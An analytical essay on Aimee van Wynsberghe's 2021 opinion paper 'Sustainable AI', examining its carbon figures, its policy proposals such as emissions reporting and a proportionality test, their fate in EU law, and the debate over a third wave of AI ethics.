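# Aimee van Wynsberghe's 2021 paper "Sustainable AI" and the third wave of AI ethics

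## What does the paper argue?

*Sustainable AI* (2021), by the technology ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe, is a six-page opinion paper about the environmental impact of artificial intelligence. It defines "Sustainable AI", which to her knowledge no earlier academic article had set out to do, and divides it into two branches. "AI for sustainability" means using AI to reach environmental or social goals. "Sustainability of AI" means measuring and reducing the harm from making and running AI itself. Van Wynsberghe thinks the second is badly neglected, and she calls on her fellow AI ethicists to put the environment at the centre of their work.

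The journal *AI and Ethics* was only a few months old when it received the manuscript on 29 January 2021. It accepted the paper on 8 February and published it on pages 213 to 218 of the August 2021 issue, according to dblp's bibliographic listing, *AI and Ethics, Volume 1*. In the journal's opening editorial, *Past the tipping point?*, MacIntyre, Medsker and Moriarty (2020) welcomed both peer-reviewed research and "thought leadership pieces" by members of the editorial board. Van Wynsberghe has been a founding editor since 2020, according to *Professor Dr Aimee van Wynsberghe*, a profile by Leopoldina, the German national academy of sciences. Her paper is labelled an "opinion paper", has eighteen references and reports no measurements of its own.

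She was also moving to the University of Bonn from Delft, where she had been teaching. She is a Canadian with a first degree in cell biology and a doctorate on the ethics of care robots. In November 2020, Bonn announced her as a Humboldt Professor, a post that came with €3.5 million in research money (University of Bonn, 2020). She was due to start on 1 February 2021, between the paper's submission and its acceptance. In the announcement, she already spoke of making Bonn "the global hub for Sustainable AI research". The paper gives the Bonn chair as her affiliation and can fairly be read as the chair's programme.

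### Some background

Training builds an AI model from data by adjusting the model's internal numbers over many passes. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Both use electricity, and the carbon footprint of each is the amount of greenhouse gases emitted as a result. This is usually measured in CO2e (carbon dioxide equivalent), which combines different gases according to their warming effect.

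Nobody measures the gases directly. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, the study on which van Wynsberghe leans most, sampled how much power the processors drew while a language model trained for up to a day. They multiplied the average by the hours a full training run takes, added a margin for cooling and other data-centre overheads, and converted the total into emissions with an average figure for the American grid. In outline:

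footprint = hours × average power × overhead × emissions per unit of electricity

The last factor varies greatly by location. Anthony, Kanding and Selvan (2020) calculated in *Carbontracker*, using 2016 averages, that training a model in Estonia could cause more than 61 times the emissions of training an equivalent one in Sweden. The formula has no term for manufacturing or disposing of the chips.

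A reader also needs the idea of sustainable development, which the World Commission on Environment and Development popularised in 1987 as development that meets present needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs (Atapattu 2020, *From "Our Common Future" to Sustainable Development Goals*). According to *Bridging the Gap* (2025), the environmental economist Edward Barbier set out three pillars that same year, environmental, social and economic, and argued that development is sustainable only where all three hold together. Van Wynsberghe took both the definition and the pillars from a literature review, Mensah's *Sustainable development* (2019). *Bridging the Gap* also notes that most writing on AI uses "sustainability" for the environment alone, so her use of all three pillars is broader than usual.

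### The case for a second branch

Van Wynsberghe first calls for a third wave of AI ethics focused on the environment, after earlier waves on superintelligence and on bias, opacity and privacy. She points out that mass farming has harmed biodiversity and mass clothing production has harmed water supplies. By early 2021, she writes, the environmental effects of anything people make and sell worldwide need to be examined. Industry and governments promise that AI will spread through every sector, and if they are right, its effects need to be examined too. The argument is neat because it relies on the promoters' own forecast and needs no particular carbon figure. It doesn't show that AI's environmental effects are large, so she supports that claim with published estimates, above all one in which developing a single language model emitted about as much carbon as five cars over their lifetimes.

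Van Wynsberghe divides Sustainable AI into two branches, AI for sustainability and the sustainability of AI. Her example of the first is Goal 7 of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, affordable and clean energy, which AI might help bring to more of the roughly 600 million people who lacked modern electricity. She calls this a good goal and asks what resources AI would use in pursuing it, since training a model also takes a lot of energy. The second branch would address that question. It covers measuring the carbon footprint of training and the computing power it takes, and finding cleaner power supplies and reusable data. She describes this branch as underdeveloped and underfunded.

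Van Wynsberghe borrows a remark from Strubell and colleagues that the energy used to train a neural network might be better used to heat a family's home. Their point was about limited supplies of renewable power. She stretches it to the whole planet, arguing that the world is putting the training of programs that play the board game Go ahead of electricity for those 600 million people. This is a forceful point about priorities, but it is shaky as a claim about energy, because cancelling a training run in one country would not provide the power lines needed in another.

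Van Wynsberghe then makes her central claim, that AI for sustainability "cannot be achieved without simultaneously addressing the sustainability of AI." She offers little argument for so strong a "cannot". The obvious argument is that a model that saves less carbon than its training emitted increases total emissions, and nobody can know whether this has happened without measuring the training emissions. That is a good reason to measure, but it doesn't make measurement a condition of success, since a small model that saves a great deal of energy does so whether or not anyone recorded its footprint. The claim is easier to defend as a rule about justification, that anyone who presents an AI system as good for the planet should account for what the system itself consumes.

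Van Wynsberghe contrasts her position with that of the Viennese philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, whose opinion paper *AI for climate* had appeared in the same journal a few months earlier. Coeckelbergh (2020) proposed using AI against environmental and climate problems, for instance to manage energy use or track deforestation. Van Wynsberghe classes this as AI for sustainability and agrees with it, but says that the sustainability of AI also needs attention. A reader who knows Coeckelbergh only from her paper would conclude that he had overlooked this.

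The phrase van Wynsberghe quotes from Coeckelbergh comes from his conclusion, but much earlier his paper has a full section on why AI can be bad for the climate. He cites the same estimate by Strubell and colleagues and the same carbontracker paper that she does. He mentions the nickel and cobalt in electronic devices, calls AI for climate purposes "a double-edged sword" unless someone deals with its energy use, and writes that developers should at the very least have to track that use. Her paper mostly adds a name for the sustainability of AI itself and ranks it equally with the use of AI for sustainability. That is a real contribution, since a named concern is easier to fund and study, but the contrast between the two papers is much smaller than she suggests.

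### Three tensions and a choice

What makes Sustainable AI "sustainable", in van Wynsberghe's account, is that it inherits the difficulties of sustainable development. Her abstract and conclusion list three tensions:

- between innovation in AI and the fair distribution of resources;
- between justice within one generation and justice across generations;
- between the environment, society and the economy.

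Van Wynsberghe develops the three tensions unevenly. She illustrates the tension between innovation and fair distribution with the electricity example. She asks that the global debate on AI openly discuss the tension between environment, society and economy, alongside human rights. On the tension between generations, she quotes Mensah but gives no case in which helping people alive now would burden people not yet born. A model that brings cheap power to poor households today but runs on coal would be one such case. Coeckelbergh covers this tension more fully. He asks whether a generation that did not cause climate change should bear the burden of it, and whether young people in countries safe from flooding must change how they live for the sake of people who are not safe.

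Van Wynsberghe then rejects technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a path that societies can only follow. She writes that AI need not be used for every purpose, and that developers, industry leaders, consumers, citizens and policy makers choose where to use it. The rest of the paper depends on this claim, because limiting training makes sense only if some of it is optional. She also applies the word "sustain" to values as well as resources, arguing that a society should decide which values it wants to keep, such as privacy, dignity or fairness, and make sure that AI does not weaken them.

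This wider use of the word is a problem because van Wynsberghe includes "economic models for societies" among the things AI must be compatible with sustaining, and an economic model may be a cause of the environmental damage. The paper offers no test for deciding what deserves to be sustained. She and Gry Hasselbalch came closer to one in a later text, *Artificial intelligence power and sustainability*, where "sustainable" requires people to ask which practices in AI they want to maintain and which they want to repair or change.

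### The proposals

She first recommends treating AI as a social experiment conducted on society. The idea appears earlier in van de Poel's *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015). He calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience operating it to judge its benefits and risks. He argues that predictions will miss some effects, so a society should introduce such a technology gradually, watch what happens and make corrections. Because the experiment can hurt people, it must also meet ethical conditions, which he derives from the rules for medical research on human subjects: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and being just.

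Van Wynsberghe had applied van de Poel's approach to AI in a June 2020 study for the European Parliament, STOA's *Artificial intelligence* (2020), which dealt with AI in public services. In it she proposed that organisations log their ethical decisions before they deploy a system. Kritikos (2020), in *Artificial intelligence*, a summary for the Parliament's research service, picks out three of the study's policy options as the most applicable: a certificate for "data hygiene", a clear statement of what an AI application is for, and an accountability report. None of them concerns energy. In 2021 van Wynsberghe extended the approach to the environment in a few sentences, asking for safeguards to protect "people and planet". It fits only loosely, because van de Poel designed it for effects that nobody can foresee, whereas a developer can estimate the electricity use of a training run quite well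 in advance. Another of van Wynsberghe's proposals depends on such estimates.

She also wants governments to set up task forces that consult experts on AI's environmental impact and turn their advice into policy. She would require companies and public institutions to report the carbon emissions of all their training and tuning (refining or re-purposing an existing model), with no lower limit on size. She argues that public money should go to small and medium-sized firms that work on making AI itself sustainable, not only to those that use AI for environmental goals.

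Van Wynsberghe's most original proposal is a "proportionality framework". Public and private institutions, such as the European Commission, would assess whether training or tuning a model for a given task is proportionate to the environmental impact, especially for AI that the state uses. In her only worked example, policy makers might forbid tuning a large language model to recruit staff or predict which employees are about to quit, because the environmental impact is too high for a task so "menial (not to mention ethically problematic)". The ethical objection in parentheses undermines the example. If software that predicts resignations is objectionable in itself, it would still be objectionable if it ran entirely on wind power, so the example doesn't help determine how much carbon an acceptable task may emit. She does not say how to value a task or how much environmental impact would be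 disproportionate to it.

Van Wynsberghe points to carbontracker, free software by Anthony and colleagues, as a way to enforce a limit. By default, it measures the energy used in a single pass through the training data, extrapolates to the full run, and uses a forecast of how clean the local electricity will be to predict the total carbon footprint. A user who finds the prediction too high can stop the training. Anthony and colleagues tested it on small medical-imaging models running on one graphics processor, and its carbon predictions differed from the measured values by 7 to 20 per cent.

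In their design, training stops "at the user's discretion". They do not dispute the need for research that takes a lot of computing, but they want its impact kept small. Van Wynsberghe quotes the phrase about discretion, then proposes that the law should require technology companies to use such tools and to halt training when the predicted impact passes a limit. This would turn a voluntary aid for researchers into an instrument of regulation, and someone other than the user would have to set the limit, though she does not say who.

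### What the paper leaves unsettled

The paper describes Sustainable AI as a field of research, an umbrella term for two branches (AI for sustainability and the sustainability of AI), and a movement to change the whole life cycle of AI products "towards greater ecological integrity and social justice". The same project can be judged differently under each description. Suppose engineers train a model to balance wind power on a national grid and never record the electricity it took. Their work counts as Sustainable AI under the umbrella term because it belongs to the first branch, but it falls short of the movement's standards because they ignored the second. For a field of research, it is something to study. Van Wynsberghe needs the umbrella term to classify other people's projects and the movement to criticise them, but she never says which use has priority.

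Van Wynsberghe includes social justice in her definition of sustainable AI, but she states that the paper "is not meant to engage with each of the three pillars". Its purpose is to remind readers that AI harms the environment. She does touch on justice, for example when she mentions households without electricity and poorer countries where others dump electronic waste. But one of the three recommendations of Strubell and colleagues was that academic researchers should have equitable access to computing power, which they thought a publicly funded computing centre could provide. Van Wynsberghe puts that recommendation in a footnote. Her narrow focus is reasonable for an opinion piece of this length, but it leaves the social half of the definition undeveloped, with no account of who owes what to whom.

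Van Wynsberghe says that Sustainable AI should address the whole life cycle of AI, which she lists as design, training, development, validation, re-tuning, implementation and use, but nearly all her evidence concerns training and tuning. She gives no estimate for inference, which falls under use, and both the reporting duty and the proportionality test apply only to training and tuning. She mentions data centres' demand for energy and cooling only in passing.

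Van Wynsberghe later added detail to the two branches in an interview in AlgorithmWatch's *Stuck in an Unsustainable Infrastructure* (2022). She explained them by describing the physical things AI requires: minerals mined in horrific conditions, the water and land data centres use, and discarded servers that end up in Asian countries. The 2021 paper mentions electronic waste only as a cautionary example from other industries, alongside farming and clothing.

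## Do the paper's carbon figures support its policy proposals?

Van Wynsberghe opens her paper with two carbon figures. She says that training a single language model can emit about 600,000 lb of carbon dioxide, as much as five cars over their lifetimes, and that AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, emitted 96 tonnes in 40 days of training. The first figure was at least 18 times too high, and the second seems to come from a blog post. The first error arose because Google had not reported the energy it used, which supports her proposal to make such reporting a duty. The figures give much weaker support to her idea of barring some tasks on carbon grounds.

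### The five cars

The exact figure in the study by Strubell and colleagues is 626,155 lb, or 284 tonnes. It covers a neural architecture search, in which a computer tries out thousands of model designs to find a better one, rather than an ordinary training run. Google researchers had run this search to improve on the Transformer, a standard design for machine translation. For one ordinary training run of a large Transformer, the figure in the same table is 192 lb, about a tenth of the emissions from one passenger's return flight between New York and San Francisco.

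The calculation for the search is short:

1,515.43 watts × 274,120 hours × 1.58 ÷ 1,000 = 656,347 kilowatt-hours

656,347 kilowatt-hours × 0.954 lb per kilowatt-hour = 626,155 lb

The wattage is the estimated draw of a machine with eight graphics processors, 1.58 allows for cooling and other overheads, and 0.954 is the American average for emissions. Google's researchers had reported that the search took 979 million training steps. A large Transformer takes 84 hours to complete 300,000 steps, so Strubell and colleagues multiplied 84 hours by about 3,260. The resulting number of hours is the weak point, because it is right only if every design in the search was as large as a large Transformer and processed as much data at each step.

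Neither was true, as *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) explained in April 2021, two months after the journal accepted van Wynsberghe's paper. Google had tested the candidate designs on a smaller Transformer, which cut the computation per step by a factor of 2.3, and with an eighth as much data per step, which cut it by a further factor of 8. The published figure was therefore 18.7 times too high, and the search would have emitted about 15 tonnes in an average American data centre. In Google's own data centre in Georgia, with more efficient chips and lower overheads, it emitted 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the published figure.

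Seven of the nine people who wrote the correction worked at Google, and they included everyone who had run the search. They had an interest in a low number. But anyone can derive the factor of 18.7 from published descriptions of the search and published training speeds, and the writers thank Strubell for suggestions on the paper. Only the further drop from 15 tonnes to 3.2 depends on Google's own measurements.

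Van Wynsberghe could not have known any of this in January 2021, but she could have known that the figure was for a search. Her fourth section says so, while her introduction attributes it to "training a single, deep learning, natural language processing (NLP) model". The mistake was easy to make, because Strubell and colleagues list the search under the heading "Training one model", and a 2019 MIT Technology Review headline compared a single model to five cars. But *Exploring Benefits of Transfer Learning in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) had already correctly attributed the 284 tonnes to a search, and noted that many researchers objected to calculating the figure with the American energy mix.

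The AlphaGo Zero figure is less well supported. Van Wynsberghe cites two web articles for it. One, Analytics Insight's *New MIT Neural Network Architecture May Reduce Carbon Footprint by AI*, credits "another study" without naming it. The other, on Inhabitat, credits Analytics Insight and a source called Kepler Lounge. The same numbers (96 tonnes, 1,000 hours of air travel, 23 American homes) had appeared a year earlier in a blog post by a "Mr Rocke", which members of a Go forum criticised in the thread *AlphaGo $* (2019). That post is probably the original source. Several forum members thought 96 tonnes rather low for such a project. The figure may be about right, but a blogger's estimate is a poor basis for policy.

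### Larger models

By 2021, a single training run could emit more carbon than five cars do over their lifetimes. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, emitted 552 tonnes, using performance and power figures from OpenAI. Fortune (2021) compared this to driving 120 cars for a year. By Strubell and colleagues' measure, it equals the lifetime emissions of nearly ten cars. Van Wynsberghe's sentence was therefore true of GPT-3 when she wrote it, though she did not mention that model.

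The developers of GPT-NeoX-20B, an open language model, tracked their own emissions because the press kept treating the 284 tonnes as typical. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) reports 31.7 tonnes for all of the model's development and training, a ninth as much, though the model is nearly a hundred times the size of a large Transformer. Outsiders have had to estimate the emissions of OpenAI's later models. *The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query* (2026) cites an estimate of 9,700 tonnes for GPT-4 and another of 4,300 to 15,000 tonnes for its successor, GPT-4o.

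| What the figure covers | Tonnes of CO2e | Car lifetimes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run, large Transformer | 0.09 | 0.002 | Strubell and colleagues |
| Architecture search, first estimate | 284 | 5 | Strubell and colleagues |
| The same search, average US data centre | 15.2 | 0.3 | Patterson and colleagues |
| The same search, as Google ran it | 3.2 | 0.06 | Patterson and colleagues |
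| GPT-NeoX-20B, development and training | 31.7 | 0.6 | *GPT-NeoX-20B* |
| GPT-3, training | 552 | 10 | Patterson and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, training, outside estimate | 4,300–15,000 | 75–260 | *The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query* |

Whether 15,000 tonnes, the highest estimate for GPT-4o, is a lot depends on the comparison. In *Training AI models doesn't emit that much*, the blogger Andy Masley argues that the right comparison is with other products that hundreds of millions of people use. He puts the manufacture of all iPhone 16s at about 12 million tonnes, which is 800 times as much. The comparison is fair for a general chatbot, and it shows why a carbon figure alone isn't enough to judge whether a model was worth training.

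### Does tuning cost more than training?

Van Wynsberghe's proposal to bar some uses of AI rests on another finding she takes from Strubell and colleagues, that tuning a model takes more computing than training it. Strubell and colleagues meant something narrower by tuning than she does. They estimated that a team fitting their language-analysis model to a new dataset would train it 24 times and keep the best result. One training run took 120 hours of processor time, so 24 would take 2,880. Tuning in this sense must take more computing than training once, because it consists of training the model repeatedly.

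Refining an existing model usually means fine-tuning it, or training it further on much less data, which emits little carbon. *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (2025) describes how its developers adapted general language models to medicine. The main round of fine-tuning emitted about 61 kg of carbon dioxide for each of the two smaller models, and both rounds together emitted under 1.8 tonnes for all four models. Even if the developers had needed 24 attempts at a smaller model, the total would have been about 1.5 tonnes. Patterson and colleagues list fine-tuning among the ways to save energy, since developers don't have to train a new model from scratch. A policy maker who accepted van Wynsberghe's claim would discourage one of the lower-emission ways to build a model.

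### Can carbon keep a model out of recruitment?

Van Wynsberghe's example of a ban on tuning a large language model for recruitment can be checked against the figures she relied on. Strubell and colleagues estimate that the electricity for their 24 training runs cost $118 at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is about 983 kilowatt-hours, or 940 lb of CO2e at their rate of 0.954 lb per kilowatt-hour. They give 1,984 lb for one passenger's return flight between New York and San Francisco. Flying in one candidate for an interview therefore emits about twice as much as tuning such a model, so the software would more than offset the emissions from its tuning if it made one such flight unnecessary.

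Van Wynsberghe's partial answer is that models need constant re-tuning as society changes. An employer that repeated the whole exercise every month would emit about 11,300 lb a year, slightly more than the average person in the world. Ten thousand such employers would emit around 50,000 tonnes, which is enough to take seriously and a good reason for them to share one model. But that total doesn't show that recruitment is the wrong use for the model, because emissions would be the same if hospitals were tuning it to read patients' notes.

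The argument therefore has to rest on the ethical objections that recruitment software can discriminate and that applicants it rejects may never learn why. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies on similar reasons. It classes recruitment software as high-risk because it can affect people's careers and livelihoods. The software's energy use is not a factor in that classification.

A proportionality test could still be useful for tasks that nobody objects to, but it would need a way to decide which environmental impacts are permissible. One way is to put a price on carbon and ask whether the task is worth the money. At $100 a tonne, the 940 lb from tuning would cost about $43, a negligible sum for an employer. *The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query* uses a price of roughly $27,000 a tonne, at which the same tuning would cost about $11,500, far more than the $1,238 to $4,205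 that Strubell and colleagues give for renting the computers. Whether the emissions are permissible depends on how much harm a tonne does and who should pay for it, and van Wynsberghe's paper discusses neither.

### A legal limit on training

Van Wynsberghe also proposed using carbon figures in a rule that developers must halt training when its predicted footprint passes a limit. This rule needs a tool that predicts accurately. Patterson and colleagues compared two online calculators with their own figures for particular models. Results from the ML Emissions Calculator, which van Wynsberghe recommends, ranged from about half the researchers' figure to 1.6 times as much, so a result of 100 tonnes could correspond to a researchers' figure anywhere from 61 to 189 tonnes. Results from the other, Green Algorithms, ranged from slightly below the researchers' figure to 2.4 times as much. Calculators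 like these are accurate enough to distinguish a small model from a huge one, but a company close to a legal limit would have good reason to dispute the result.

The effect of a legal limit would also depend on whether the law counted emissions before or after subtracting clean energy purchases. Google's data centre in Iowa drew power from a grid that emitted 0.478 kg per kilowatt-hour, but Patterson and colleagues arrived at 0.080 kg after subtracting the clean energy that Google bought on the same grid in the same hours. The same training run could therefore exceed the limit under the first figure but be well within it under the second.

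The more serious problem is that limiting training could increase total emissions. Suppose that training accounts for 10 per cent of the energy a model uses over its lifetime, and use for the other 90 per cent. Patterson and colleagues point out that a developer could double the training energy and still reduce the total if this cut the energy needed to run the model by 20 per cent. The total would fall from 100 units to 92. The search behind the five-car figure, van Wynsberghe's main example of waste, may well have reduced emissions in a similar way. Google used the design that the search found to build a chatbot called Meena, and the researchers estimate that this saved 48.5 tonnes, about 15 times what the search had emitted. The saving is hypothetical, because it assumes that Google would otherwise have trained an equally good Meena on the older design.

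### The growth in use

The split of energy between training and use (inference) varies by company. In 2019 the chip maker NVIDIA estimated that inference was 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and Amazon put it at 90 per cent in its cloud. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) reports Google's own measurements, in which inference took about three-fifths of the company's machine-learning energy, and machine learning as a whole took 10 to 15 per cent of its total energy in each of three sample weeks from 2019 to 2021. The paper concludes that fears of runaway growth were mistaken, and predicts that the footprint of training will shrink within the decade if the field adopts efficient models, chips and data centres.

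That forecast looks wrong for the largest models if the estimates for GPT-4o are roughly right, since they are 8 to 27 times the figure for GPT-3. The 2022 paper also cited as reassuring the growth of only 6 per cent in data centres' worldwide energy use between 2010 and 2018. In 2025 alone their electricity demand rose by 17 per cent, against 3 per cent for electricity as a whole, according to the International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Demand from data centres that specialise in AI rose by 50 per cent, according to the trade publication Enlit's report on the same research, even though the energy used per AI task had been falling at least tenfold a year.

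Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects about 950 in 2030, around 3 per cent of world demand. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* puts world consumption in 2025 at 28,600 terawatt-hours, so data centres' share that year was about 1.7 per cent. AI's own share is smaller, because much of this electricity goes to ordinary computing, such as storage and video.

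These figures are good evidence for van Wynsberghe's general concern about a technology that spreads everywhere, but they don't support her proposals. Much of the growth comes from more people using AI for more things, while her reporting duty, proportionality test and limit all apply to training and tuning, so a company could comply with all three and still double its electricity use.

### What has become law

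Of van Wynsberghe's proposals, reporting has advanced furthest. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, to document their models' energy use or estimate it from the computing power used. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission can fine developers from 2 August 2026. It is much weaker than van Wynsberghe's proposal. Developers must give the documents to regulators on request but need not publish them, and the requirement covers energy use rather than emissions. Most open-source models are exempt.

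She also wanted no lower limit on model size, but the Commission has set one. Its 2025 guidelines generally count a model as general-purpose only if training took more than 10²³ calculations, and a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duty only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computing. GPT-3 would qualify, at about 3 × 10²³ calculations, but the search behind the five-car figure took about 3 × 10²¹ and would not. Hardly any fine-tuned recruitment model would qualify either. A separate EU energy efficiency directive requires larger data centres to report their energy and water use every year, but the reports cover whole sites, so nobody can use them to work out a single model's footprint.

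There is a good case for her stronger version, and the mistaken figure is the best evidence for it. Strubell and colleagues went wrong because the details they needed were scattered through Google's paper, and Patterson and colleagues concluded that developers should publish their own figures instead of leaving outsiders to reconstruct them. Van Wynsberghe had also asked for more studies to support or refute the numbers she quoted. Some researchers now report voluntarily. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), for example, reports emissions of 60 kg for all its tracked experiments, mostly using the free tool CodeCarbon, and recommends a newer one, LLMCarbon, for language models. A legal duty would matter most for the largest developers, since small projects like this one have little to hide.

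Her remaining proposals have only loose counterparts. The AI Act's "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test AI under a regulator's supervision, resemble her idea of treating AI as a social experiment. Small firms get priority access, whether or not they work on AI's own footprint. Britain set up an AI Energy Council in 2025, where ministers meet energy and technology companies, but it focuses mainly on finding enough clean power for AI. The AI Act contains no test for weighing a model's emissions against the value of its task, and it sets no carbon limit at which training must stop.

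In November 2026, voters in the United States voted against data centres in most local ballots about them, and opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. Van Wynsberghe's proportionality framework was meant to cover "general environmental impact" as well as carbon, so it could include water use and air pollution. But carbontracker measures neither, and a household's electricity bill isn't an environmental impact.

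## Is there a third wave of AI ethics, and is it about the environment?

AI ethicists have increasingly studied the companies, supply chains and social hierarchies around AI as well as the software itself. This could reasonably be called a third wave, but it began in work on race and bias, so the environment doesn't define it, contrary to van Wynsberghe's claim. Her description of the first wave as stories about robot uprisings is also less convincing now, because leading AI companies treat losing control of their systems as a practical problem.

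### Two ways of counting to three

Van Wynsberghe describes all three waves in her opening paragraph. The first was about what AI might do one day, such as become superintelligent (far more capable than people), and "amounted to the ethics of fanciful scenarios of robot uprisings". The second was about problems with existing systems, such as opaque algorithms, biased training data and intrusive facial recognition. The third would confront "the environmental disaster of our time". The scheme is a call to action, and she hardly argues for it. She gives no dates, doesn't say what makes a group of writings a wave, and cites only one source for the first wave.

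Five months before van Wynsberghe submitted "Sustainable AI", Carly Kind described a different set of three waves in VentureBeat (2020). Kind, a human rights lawyer, was then the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation in London. In her account, philosophers dominated the first wave, when companies, governments and others published 74 sets of ethical principles or guidelines for AI between 2016 and 2019. Computer scientists led the second and tried to build fairness into the models. They were responding to evidence such as a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that sentencing software wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. The third wave, which Kind saw emerging in 2020, was about power and justice, and it involved court cases, protests and bans as well as research. In one of her examples, a Dutch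 court shut down an algorithm for detecting fraud.

Kind's scheme has no separate wave for superintelligence, and its third wave already includes the environment. She lists environmental justice among the third wave's aims, and the climate impact of training AI models among the issues it has highlighted. Van Wynsberghe does not cite Kind. If Kind is right, the environment joined a wave that had started with other concerns. Van Wynsberghe reached a similar view three years later.

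### From single systems to structures

In 2024, van Wynsberghe and Larissa Bolte, a researcher in her group at Bonn, published the fullest defence of the third wave. They say a new wave must change which ethical issues people discuss and depart from the previous wave on a matter of principle. The people involved don't have to consciously reject anything, as long as they have a substantially different view of where the important problems lie.

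On this account, the first wave of ethicists wrote about superintelligence, and the second turned to bias and opacity in systems that already existed. But second-wave ethicists treated each system in isolation, as something for engineers to correct, and third-wave ethicists do not. Bolte and van Wynsberghe describe the difference as a reversal: second-wave ethicists hope that better design will change social structures, while third-wave ethicists expect changed structures to lead to better design.

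They illustrate this with the electric car. If its electricity comes from coal, it may cause as much greenhouse gas as a petrol car, or more. Its battery needs lithium, and lithium mining can poison water and exploit miners. Nobody can tell from the car alone whether it is sustainable. Much the same is true of AI, since the emissions from a training run depend heavily on the local electricity grid. Design still matters, though, because on any given grid a model that needs half the electricity causes half the emissions.

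The underlying idea comes from an earlier paper, *From an Ethics of Carefulness to an Ethics of Desirability*, by Bolte, Vandemeulebroucke and van Wynsberghe (2022). They treat sustainability as a property of complex systems, in which many people and things interact and adapt to one another. Such a system is sustainable if it can maintain its organisation and structure while still having several ways to develop. A forest or an economy might qualify. They are interested in whether AI helps or hinders the upkeep of such systems. They don't have AI models themselves in mind, and they call the phrase "sustainable AI-systems" a misnomer at worst.

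They were responding to a German report that proposed 13 sustainability criteria for AI systems. They object that such a checklist gives no way to decide whether a good score on one criterion makes up for a bad score on another. They also accuse the report of an "ethics of carefulness", which takes the arrival of AI for granted and tries only to make it less harmful. They prefer an "ethics of desirability", which asks what kind of AI a society wants. Their model is the philosopher Andrew Feenberg's example of a house built to face the sun. That single design choice provides warmth and light as well as shelter, and someone who wanted the cheapest possible house would have built it differently.

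The weakness of Bolte and colleagues' definition is that a bad system can be stable too. A dictatorship, for example, might maintain its structure for decades. They accept that the definition is only descriptive and needs a further account of which systems are worth maintaining, but they leave that to later work. The 2021 paper also lacked such an account.

The effects of making computing more efficient are better evidence for the structural view. Bolte and van Wynsberghe cite Hilty and colleagues, who pointed out that efficiency also makes computing cheaper, so people use more of it and total energy use can rise. This fits what happened in 2025, when AI data centres' electricity demand rose sharply even though each AI task used far less energy than before. Cheaper computing is unlikely to be the only reason, since AI also became more useful, but someone who studied only the efficiency of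 a single model would have expected demand to fall.

In what they call a "political turn", Bolte and van Wynsberghe also ask why regulators and the public favour the narrow view and who gains from it. They draw on Benedetta Brevini, who argues that large companies with a history of opposing climate action like technical fixes because these excuse them from changing anything else. Bolte and van Wynsberghe themselves conclude only that treating AI systems in isolation "may well serve" powerful interests. That is plausible, but a view can benefit powerful people and still be correct. The structural view can benefit them too, since a developer could use it to blame the electricity grid for its model's emissions. Bolte and colleagues had admitted in 2022 that looking at particular systems makes it clear who has to change what.

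### What is left of the 2021 claim

Bolte and van Wynsberghe concede that many publications on Sustainable AI make no structural turn, and that writers on bias had made one earlier. Anna Lauren Hoffmann argued that technical definitions of fairness correct how outcomes are distributed between groups but leave out the social hierarchies behind the differences. Ruha Benjamin, in her 2019 book *Race After Technology*, argued that algorithms often sort people by race even without racial data, and can then make a racially divided workforce look like the result of a neutral process. Kind quoted the book in 2020 when explaining what the second wave lacked. Bolte and van Wynsberghe conclude that Sustainable AI is only part of the third wave.

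In 2021, van Wynsberghe wrote that it was time to "usher in" the third wave and that sustainable development must be at its core. By 2024, she had given up that claim in its original form. She and Bolte now thought that the wave was already under way and was defined by its method, with the environment as one of its subjects.

The new definition also fits her earlier proposals awkwardly. Bolte and van Wynsberghe give lower emissions from individual training runs as an example of improving AI in isolation, and a carbon limit on each run would aim at that. But a law imposing the limit on every company would fit their description of the third wave, because it would change the structure in which companies work in order to get better design. If the same proposal can count as third-wave or not, the definition isn't precise enough to sort writings into waves.

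Rachel Bergmann and Sonja Solomun had already objected, in *From Tech to Justice*, that research on sustainable AI measured energy and pollution in the abstract and overlooked particular places, such as the California neighbourhoods known as "Diesel Death Zones" or farms that compete with data centres for water. They wanted critics of AI to adopt the aims of the environmental justice movement, which opposes the disproportionate exposure of people of colour to pollution. Adding carbon to the list of ethical issues would not satisfy them, because a carbon total doesn't show who is exposed to the pollution.

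Van Wynsberghe has since used "sustainable" to mean much more than environmentally sustainable. In *Artificial intelligence power and sustainability*, she and Gry Hasselbalch list discrimination, surveillance and the microtargeting of voters as ways AI is unsustainable. She had assigned most of these concerns to the second wave. Defined this broadly, sustainability covers much of AI ethics and no longer distinguishes a wave about the environment.

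There is good evidence for the more modest claim that AI ethics had neglected the environment. Bolte and colleagues cite a review of 84 AI ethics documents, of which only 14 addressed sustainability and only one referred to AI's ecological footprint. Bergmann and Solomun found just one paper at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, that mentioned sustainability, climate or environmental impact. A gap that large justified starting a new field of research, whether or not that field is called a wave.

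### Were the early ethicists writing about robot uprisings?

Van Wynsberghe cites only one source for the first wave, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 handbook chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The chapter begins with a bank whose algorithm turns down Black mortgage applicants although it isn't given their race. The algorithm may be using their addresses. Bostrom and Yudkowsky want algorithms that people can inspect and predict, and they want someone to be responsible when a system fails. Van Wynsberghe assigns such concerns to the second wave, but the chapter came out two years before the ProPublica investigation that she cites for bias.

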